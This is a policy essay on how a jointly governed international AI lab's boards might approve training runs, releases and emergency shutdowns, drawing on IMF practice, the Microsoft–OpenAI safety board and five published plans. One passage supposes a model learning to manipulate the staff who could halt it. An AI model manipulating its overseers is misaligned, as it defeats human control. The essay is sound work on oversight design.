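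A board might learn more about the staff's work if its members lived nearby. At the governors' first meeting, in Savannah, Georgia, in March 1946, Keynes and the US Treasury were still arguing over whether directors should be part-time or full-time. The compromise required each director and alternate to ensure that one of them was always available at headquarters. In practice, this produced the resident board that the Americans wanted.

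The case for a non-resident board has changed little since then. Governments might send more senior people, who would concentrate on strategy and judge the staff from a distance. Instructions also travel faster than they did in 1946, so a director no longer has to live in Washington and act alone. The 2008 evaluation considered the idea and rejected it. It found that senior officials at other organisations attended a few meetings and then sent junior staff in their place. Part-time members also knew less about the work. Some interviewees thought that governments without a presence at headquarters would try to regain one by interfering in staff appointments. The host country, whose officials are always close by, would gain an unfair advantage.

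They recommended instead that the board stay resident but meet for perhaps one week a month, so that directors had more time to prepare and to consult their capitals. A few directors might then live in their home countries. For a joint AI lab, this timetable would bring back some of the delay that a standing body is meant to remove, unless the board could also meet at short notice.

Thimann, Just and Ritter (2009), in *Strengthening the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, proposed having both a resident and a non-resident board. They pointed out that the directors had received more than 70,000 pages of documents in 2007, nearly 200 a day, and spent only 6 per cent of their time on the world economy as a whole. The non-resident board, made up of 12 very senior officials, would meet three or four times a year to discuss risks to the international financial system. The resident board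 would be larger and would handle individual countries and daily business.

The division seems sensible for routine work but doubtful in a crisis. The resident board would have handled crisis loans only up to the normal size limits. The Greek loan far exceeded those limits and involved a threat to the whole euro area, so it would presumably have gone to the board that met three or four times a year. Restarting a dangerous training run at an AI lab would raise the same problem, because it is urgent, technical and political at once. Thimann and colleagues acknowledged that their plan had no precedent and that the two boards would have to respect the boundary between them.

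In June 2011, as a candidate for Managing Director, Christine Lagarde defended the IMF's resident board, telling its directors that their work gave the Fund's actions legitimacy. She was probably sincere, but the directors were about to choose between the candidates, so she was unlikely to argue against a resident board.

A lab with eight founders could get much of the benefit of both arrangements from a single board. Its senior members would stay in their capitals, and each would have a technically trained deputy at the lab who read the test results and attended staff meetings. The deputies would have no agenda separate from the board's, so there would be no boundary between the two to argue about. They would need terms of at least three years and a job to return to at home, so that their careers did not depend on pleasing the lab.

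### The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried something similar for AI in 2021, when they established procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, they agreed that the board would review models above certain capability thresholds before their first release, and they used the process for several models, including GPT-4. Like the board of a joint lab, it was supposed to make partners with different interests wait for a common approval. However, its members represented companies, so it was not a standing body in the sense used here.

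In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, later testified about it in court. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model posed no huge risk but the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

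The information also failed to reach OpenAI's own directors, one level up, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In winter 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell them about the test in India. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions (Fortune, 2024). Two of the directors who succeeded them, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, answered Toner's public criticism in an article.

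If these accounts are right, both links failed without anyone having to outvote a board. Microsoft's staff could put the model online without the safety board's approval, and OpenAI's directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what that board had decided. Both problems are fairly easy to fix. The release software could require a digital key held by the board's secretary, and the secretary could send every decision directly to the full council. A key would not stop a partner that already had its own copy of the model, so a joint lab should be slow to hand out copies.

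Public accounts do not make clear whether the joint board still reviews models. A Safety and Security Committee, drawn from the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now oversees how the company develops and releases models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes the committee as "supposedly" having the power to halt a release. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with technical knowledge, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he hoped to contribute expertise, but advised outsiders to judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results they could verify.

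### What a board needs to judge for itself

A board cannot question management's account of a model unless someone outside management has examined the model. The deputies in the eight-member example could do some of this work, but they would duplicate each other's efforts. A small team of analysts working for the whole board would be cheaper and would give every member the same facts. The board should hire and dismiss these analysts itself. For the same reason, the 2008 evaluators wanted the IMF's directors to have money to hire outside experts and a formal say in appointing the Fund's secretary and chief lawyer.

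The analysts should receive test results directly from the computers that produce them, at the same time as management, and should repeat some of the tests. If they repeat one in ten, chosen at random, and management has misreported ten results, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If management has misreported only one, the chance is 10 per cent. Random checks can therefore expose habitual misreporting but will probably miss a single decisive error, so the analysts should always repeat the few tests on which a release depends.

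Members also need somewhere to discuss the results without management in the room. At the IMF, where the Managing Director chairs the board, committees led by directors could serve this purpose. But Chelsky found in *The Role and Evolution of Executive Board Standing Committees* that these committees met only about 24 times a year between 2003 and 2007, compared with almost 400 board meetings, and the Managing Director proposed their members. A lab could avoid part of this problem by having a government representative chair its board.

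Outside evaluators are the third source of independent information. The best current example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

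The arrangement soon produced a disagreement that a board would need to know about. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A board that relied on the company's report would have underestimated how quickly its decisions were going out of date.

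Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have to take much of the conclusion on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also has no power to stop a training run or a release, and it has access because the company chose to grant it.

The terms of voluntary access vary by company. OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme the company announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, that will work on site under agreed rules on scope, disputes and publication.

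A joint lab's founding treaty could give evaluators a right of access that management cannot withdraw. The board represents the owners, so it should receive the evaluators' reports unredacted, even if the public version omits a good deal. Anthropic's reason for redacting would apply less to the board, because its members would have clearances and would not be competitors. It would still apply to some extent, since some member governments will have AI companies of their own to help.

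Evaluators are little help to a board that doesn't act on their work. The IMF's directors have endorsed about 85 per cent of the recommendations from their Independent Evaluation Office, but an outside panel concluded in a report published by the IMF that the directors had missed the opportunity to use the office effectively for oversight. A lab's board could require management to answer each of the evaluators' objections in writing before it votes on a release.

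A board could plausibly make its own decision about a release or a restart within a few days if it had its own analysts, unfiltered results and evaluators already inside the lab. Otherwise, it would mostly be deciding whether to trust the director-general. Even a well-equipped board could not run new tests on an unfamiliar model within a 12-hour deadline, so in the first hours of an emergency it would have to rely on what its analysts already knew.

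## Standing bodies in plans for a joint AI lab

Between January 2025 and January 2026, researchers published at least five plans for putting the development of advanced AI under government control. None has a standing body that acts between sessions of a full council and answers to it. One has a council with only advisers and management below it, and two each have a small governing board with no council above it. The fourth concerns a single government, and the fifth leaves the question to the founders.

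### Who would govern

The Centre for Future Generations wants European countries and a few partners to build a laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its Member Representative Board would be the full council rather than a standing body, because every member country would have a seat and no body would rank above it. If every state in the European Economic Area joined, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada, the board would have 33 national seats. The European Commission might also get a seat. Two boards of independent experts would advise the representatives, who would also get a quarterly report from management.

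The Centre models the lab on ESA, where it says the Council handles strategy and the director-general handles operations. That description omits the committees and programme boards between them. The Centre seems to want no such bodies in the lab. It worries that countries with a say over individual programmes would favour their own industries, so it limits them to a few high-stakes decisions, which a full council can take itself. This works as long as those decisions arise in time for the council's scheduled meetings.

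Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a working note by the philosopher William MacAskill, who expects many of its details to be wrong. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do almost any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Under his proposal, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight countries would share 15 per cent, and votes would be allocated according to equity.

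Under MacAskill's plan, countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on a board of governors. Intelsat, on which the plan draws heavily, also had an assembly where every member state had a vote. MacAskill's project would have no assembly, so a country that invested less than 1 per cent would have no seat. An investor with a majority of the votes would have little need for a standing body, because it could decide most things alone at any time. MacAskill accepts that one investor could have this much control, partly for speed and partly because he doubts that the United States would otherwise join.

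*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that restricts AI development. It does not found a laboratory, but its rules for approving training runs are unusually precise. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, oversees a technical body with its own director-general. The other parties have no assembly, although the two powers can invite some of them to join a discussion. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to consent to changes.

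In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government, which would have no council of states to consult, might run such a project safely. She puts a civilian board of technical experts between the political leadership and the researchers, modelled on two American nuclear safety bodies with about five members each. The board would have binding powers, making it stronger than the advisory boards in the Centre's plan.

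The fifth plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), proposes a partnership of countries that have AI talent and computers but cannot keep up with the United States and China alone. It calls for "agile and streamlined" governance that avoids long searches for consensus and combines oversight by member states with autonomy for the appointed leaders. It specifies no board, voting rule or deadline, so as not to pre-empt the founders. That is sensible diplomacy, since governments might object to a detailed voting rule before they had agreed to the idea of a partnership. But the partnership can avoid long searches for consensus only if some members can be outvoted, and the founders would still have to agree on which ones.

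| Plan | Who approves a large training run | Who approves a release | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Full council, by a weighted supermajority for major decisions | The same | None for votes |
| Forethought | A simple majority of votes, which the United States holds alone | Two-thirds of votes, and in one version two-thirds of the founders | None |
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | The agreement founds no lab | Emergency limits lapse after 30 days |
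| Hastings-Woodhouse | Expert board, by supermajority | Expert board, for use inside the project | Hours, after an emergency stop |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Left to the founders | Left to the founders | None |

### Approving a training run

On training runs, where a lab least needs a standing body, the plans differ mainly on whether politicians or experts should judge the risk.

The Centre for Future Generations prefers politicians, arguing that AI is already a geopolitical matter and that a board that appeared neutral would only encourage governments to use their influence behind the scenes. Under its plan, experts on a Scaling and Deployment Board would propose any major increase in scale, and the council would approve or reject it. The experts would not work for the Executive Director, so management could not decide what reaches the council. Directors at the IMF complained that management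 there did this.

The plan is less clear about who approves its Responsible Governance Plan, a document that would specify when the lab needs stricter oversight. In one passage the Executive Director must approve the document, and could therefore block closer supervision of his or her own work. Another passage leaves final approval to the council, which is the better rule.

Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a board of experts, which would vote before a training run starts, after the main phase of training, before staff use the model in their own research, and before they give it wider permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to go ahead. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. She doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for a much more advanced model, so she expects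 the project to pause. Political leaders would still make decisions such as whether to negotiate with a rival state. She admits that the political and expert decisions are hard to separate, since fear of falling behind may change how much risk the experts tolerate.

A joint lab could require approval from both experts, who would rule on the safety case, and governments, who would decide whether the training run is worthwhile. This would add a second veto, and experts who disliked the whole project could stop it by asking for evidence that nobody can produce.

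MacAskill's list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, does not include the project's own training runs. The United States could therefore start one alone. The other founders could influence the decision only beforehand, by voting on the safety policy that the project must follow, which needs a two-thirds majority. Members also promise not to train models with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations outside the project unless the project permits it. Granting permission isn't on the list either, so the United States could apparently approve a run by an American company without any other country's vote.

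Scher and colleagues propose a far stricter rule. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations unless the technical body allows an exception. For runs between 10²² and that limit, inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the site and approve the run in writing. If either inspector does nothing, the run cannot start. Two rivals might accept this, because each is mainly afraid of what the other will build. In a lab with twenty members, such a rule would soon leave the computers idle, because any member could stop a run by staying silent.

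### Approving a release

Both versions of MacAskill's plan treat publishing a model's weights as a major decision. His summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, but it makes a large difference because publication could be approved with fewer than six founding members in favor.

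If the two-thirds refers to all the equity, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points on top of its 52. The other eight founders hold 15 between them, so all nine together just pass the threshold. But the plan also offers 23 per cent of the equity to new investors, in stages, and companies that buy shares get no votes. Suppose that the project counts only equity with voting rights, and that no new country has bought any. The voting equity is then at most 77 per cent of the total, made up of the founders' 67 and 10 reserved for countries that comply with the rules. The American share of the vote is

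52/77 = 67.5 per cent

The United States alone could then publish a model's weights. It would lose this power once new countries had bought more than 1 per cent of the equity, or more than 11 per cent if the reserved shares carry no votes. Under the summary's second condition, it would need five other founders from the start. No group could publish without the United States, because everyone else together has at most 48 per cent. A treaty that sets a threshold in votes should therefore define which votes make up the total.

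Forethought's plan also includes a technical safeguard. If it proves feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed. The encryption would enforce this voting rule even against the country that hosts the computers. It would protect a stored model better than a running one, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them.

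The Centre's council would approve major releases in the same way as training runs, with votes partly weighted by investment. The plan does not specify the size of the supermajority or how often the council would meet. It suggests giving the Commission a tie-breaking vote, which would be useful mostly for minor matters, since a tied proposal already fails if it needs a supermajority. The council would also have to approve each country's representative by supermajority. In a crisis, a government that wanted to replace its usual delegate with a minister or an expert might need the council's approval before that person could vote.

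### Stopping quickly

The plans with emergency powers let someone act without waiting for governments to meet. In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, any member of the technical staff could ask a designated colleague to halt a training run. The project would keep that colleague away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have about an hour to justify the halt to the internal auditors and risk monitors. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Only the board could decide whether to resume, and the decision would require a supermajority.

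She recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, and suggests that staff could instead be allowed only to request a pause. Fast reporting is possible. An American system for urgent intelligence was set up in 1959, and in its first year it cut the time taken to inform the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

MacAskill proposes fitting the data centres with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members can access. The switches would mainly protect against the United States taking over the project, but they would also work in an accident.

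Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can pause a training run until it decides that continuing is safe. However, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could apparently cancel a pause in its own country. The technical body's director-general can also change the limits on training immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the United States and China fail to agree on a stricter limit, the looser one returns even if no one has judged it safe.

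A joint lab that copied the 30-day rule would need someone to confirm emergency measures in time. With quarterly sessions and a 28-day deadline for papers, only about 2 per cent of unplanned items would reach the council within 30 days, so nearly every emergency measure would lapse before an ordinary session could confirm it. Two governments can confirm a measure by telephone, but twenty would need a special session or a standing body.

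### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit laboratory for open research that is too long-term for venture capital and too large for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

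The founders had not published the lab's statutes by 5 December 2026, so the public cannot yet know who will approve a training run or a release, or by what majority. The lab is to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that EU countries can use to run a digital project together. The Commission has promised to speed up its approval. EU law requires an EDIC to have at least a director and an assembly of members, which takes the main decisions. The statutes may add a body between the two but do not have to.

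The statutes will also have to define the role of companies. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, out of just over €1 billion in initial funding. If votes were allocated by funding alone, the companies could outvote the governments. The Centre for Future Generations would give companies only an advisory role, and MacAskill would sell them non-voting shares.

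The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year of time on GPUs, the chips that most AI developers use for training, for five years. Weighting votes by contribution would therefore require setting a price for an hour of computing. At €1.60 an hour, the countries' computing time would be worth as much as the companies' €800 million.

That amount of computing equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or fewer than half of the 24,000 in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. If the chips were like Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, a single run using a year's supply would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues would ban a run a hundredth of that size, while MacAskill's treaty would allow one seven times that size without permission. EFAI's founders are likely to face ordinary disputes about money and shared computers well before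 a decision about a dangerous model. If the statutes include procedures for handling disputes and decisions, the founders will have some time to test them.

### An illustrative design

The design below is an illustration. No government or research group has proposed it, and other numbers would be just as defensible.

Suppose 20 governments set up a lab. Their full council meets every quarter, needs papers 28 days ahead, and can hold a special session by secure video within five days. Between sessions, a board of nine governments acts for it. Each government has one vote in either body. The board has its own analysts, who receive test results at the same time as management. Any four of the 20 governments can refer a board decision to the council within two days, and the council then needs 11 votes to decide.

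| | Starting a large training run | Releasing a model over the internet | Shutting a model down after a theft of its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The council approves the run, and the board can hold the start | The board | The head of security, then the board |
| Deadline | An ordinary session for the council; five days for the board | Ten days after the final test results | At once for the shutdown; 12 hours for a first vote; three days for a meeting on restarting |
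| Majority | 14 of 20 to approve; 5 of 9 to hold | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 to restart within 12 hours; 5 of 9 at the meeting |
| If members stay silent | The run starts if the analysts confirm that it meets the council's conditions | No release | The model stays off |
| Who can call it in | Four governments | Four governments | Four governments for a restart; nobody for the shutdown |

#### Starting a large training run

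Suppose the lab wants to begin a run on 1 September. It must send its papers by 2 June, and on 30 June the council approves the run with a budget, a limit on computing and a list of test results that would stop it. On 25 August the analysts report that the lab has met the conditions. The board has until 30 August to hold the start, and governments have until 1 September to call in its decision. If they do, the council decides by 6 September. If the papers arrive on 3 June instead, the council cannot discuss the run until the end of September.

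If the analysts confirm the conditions, the board's silence counts as consent, because the council has already voted for the run and the lab can stop it later. Otherwise, the run needs five votes to start. This gives a lot of power to the analysts, who are employees and not government representatives. If most of the board is on holiday in late August, their report effectively decides whether the run starts.

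The board can also contradict the council. Suppose that 14 governments voted for the run and six against it. If the board had been filled by lottery, the six would have a majority of its nine seats about 4 per cent of the time, and could then hold up a run that the council had just approved. The supporters could call in the decision and win, but the run would be delayed by a week. The six can cause a similar delay even without seats on the board, since four of them are enough to call in the start. A rule against calling in a run on grounds the council has already considered would help, although somebody would then have to judge which grounds were new.

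#### Releasing a model

When the final test results arrive, the board has ten days to vote on the release, and governments then have two days to call in its decision. If no decision is made by the deadline, the release is refused. An uncontested release takes at most 12 days and a contested one at most 17, compared with an average of 74 days for a council that meets quarterly.

The call-in right makes up for most of the weakness of a small board. Suppose only eight of the 20 governments want the release. A board filled by lot would approve it 4 per cent of the time. In those cases, at least nine of the 12 opponents would have no seat, but any four opponents could still stop the release. Even if each of the 12 had only a 50 per cent chance of reacting within two days, fewer than four would react about 7 per cent of the time. The release would therefore go ahead against the majority's wishes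 in about 0.3 per cent of cases.

Supporters of a release can also use this right. If 14 governments want the release, the board rejects it 22 per cent of the time, but four supporters can then take it to the council, where 14 votes are more than enough to approve it.

But this protection means that the board's decision is final only when fewer than four governments are determined to oppose it. Four can send any release to the council, so the board saves ministers' time on routine releases but adds up to 12 days to controversial ones. Raising the threshold from four governments to eight would let the board settle more cases, but seven governments with strong objections could then no longer send a release to the council.

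Secrecy is harder to fix because governments without a seat need to see the test results to use their call-in right properly, so the results have to reach 20 capitals within two days. When a model is more dangerous, governments have more reason to call in its release, but there is also more reason not to circulate the evidence. The lab could let each government send one security-cleared official to read the results on site, which would be safer but would use up much of the two days.

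These rules cover only access over the internet. The board would prepare the decision on whether to publish the weights, but the council would make it, so there would be no board decision to call in. Publication would need 14 council votes, and absent governments would count as voting no.

#### Shutting a model down after a theft

On a Friday evening, the lab's security team discovers that somebody has copied the weights of a model that customers use over the internet. The head of security disconnects the model at once under standing orders. By Saturday morning the board can restart it, but only with six votes, because nobody knows whether the intruder is still in the system. The board must meet by Monday evening, and five votes are then enough for a restart. Governments have until Wednesday to call in the restart. If they do, the council meets by the following Monday, ten days after the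 shutdown.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority to resume training after a pause. Requiring five votes out of nine to reconnect a public service is looser, but users suffer while the service is off, and the lab can always disconnect it again.

The 12-hour vote could easily fail because too few governments answer in time. Suppose all nine governments want the model back on, perhaps because the alarm was false. If each has a 60 per cent chance of answering in time, the chance of collecting six votes is about 48 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it rises to 91 per cent. Regular drills would therefore improve the vote's reliability more than changing the required majority.

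The larger problem is that shutting down the lab's copy does not disable the stolen one. A shutdown can still be worthwhile, because an intruder may be about to take a newer model, and someone who can study the stolen weights may find ways round the public service's safeguards. Keeping the model off by default is right on the first night but may be wrong within a week, because the thief can use the model to attack computer networks while the lab's customers cannot use it to defend them. The board could reopen a restricted service for hospitals and network defenders on Monday, if there are five votes in favour and the security team can vouch for the servers.

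The design offers no good solution if the suspect is a member state. Under the ordinary rules, that government would see the evidence, vote on the restart and be able to join a call-in. Excluding it would amount to an accusation, which somebody would have to make within hours and on little evidence. The council's lawyer might have the power to withhold papers from a member for three days at the analysts' request. That would protect the investigation, but a member wrongly suspected could leave the lab.

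The board also can do little to warn the rest of the world. A warning is urgent and can't be taken back, and it may tell the thief what the lab knows. Standing orders could let the head of security inform national cybersecurity agencies in confidence on the first night, without naming a suspect. A public accusation should wait until the council approves it with 14 votes.

### What the votes do not control

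The three decisions do not cover the period between training and release, when only the lab's staff can use the model. Staff may let it write code, run experiments or help design its successor for months, and someone could steal it during that time. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before internal use and before any widening of a model's permissions, which would cover much of this period. A joint lab could give both decisions to the board, requiring six votes to approve and counting silence as refusal. It would then have to define internal use narrowly enough that the board did not vote on every experiment.

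These rules also depend on who controls the computers. If one country hosts the data centre, its government could seize the machines or order the lab to keep running a model that the board had ordered shut down. The kill switches and divided weights in Forethought's plan are meant to guard against this, but they have to match the voting rules. If each of 20 governments had its own switch, any one of them could keep a model off after the other 19 had voted to restart it.

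The lab could instead divide a restart key among the nine board members so that any five could use it together. A majority of the board could then restart the model without the host's consent, as long as the host did not cut the power. But five members could also restart it on the first night, when the rules require six votes, or during the two days when other governments may still call in the decision. To prevent that, the lab would need a second key held by the council's secretary, who could then block a restart alone.
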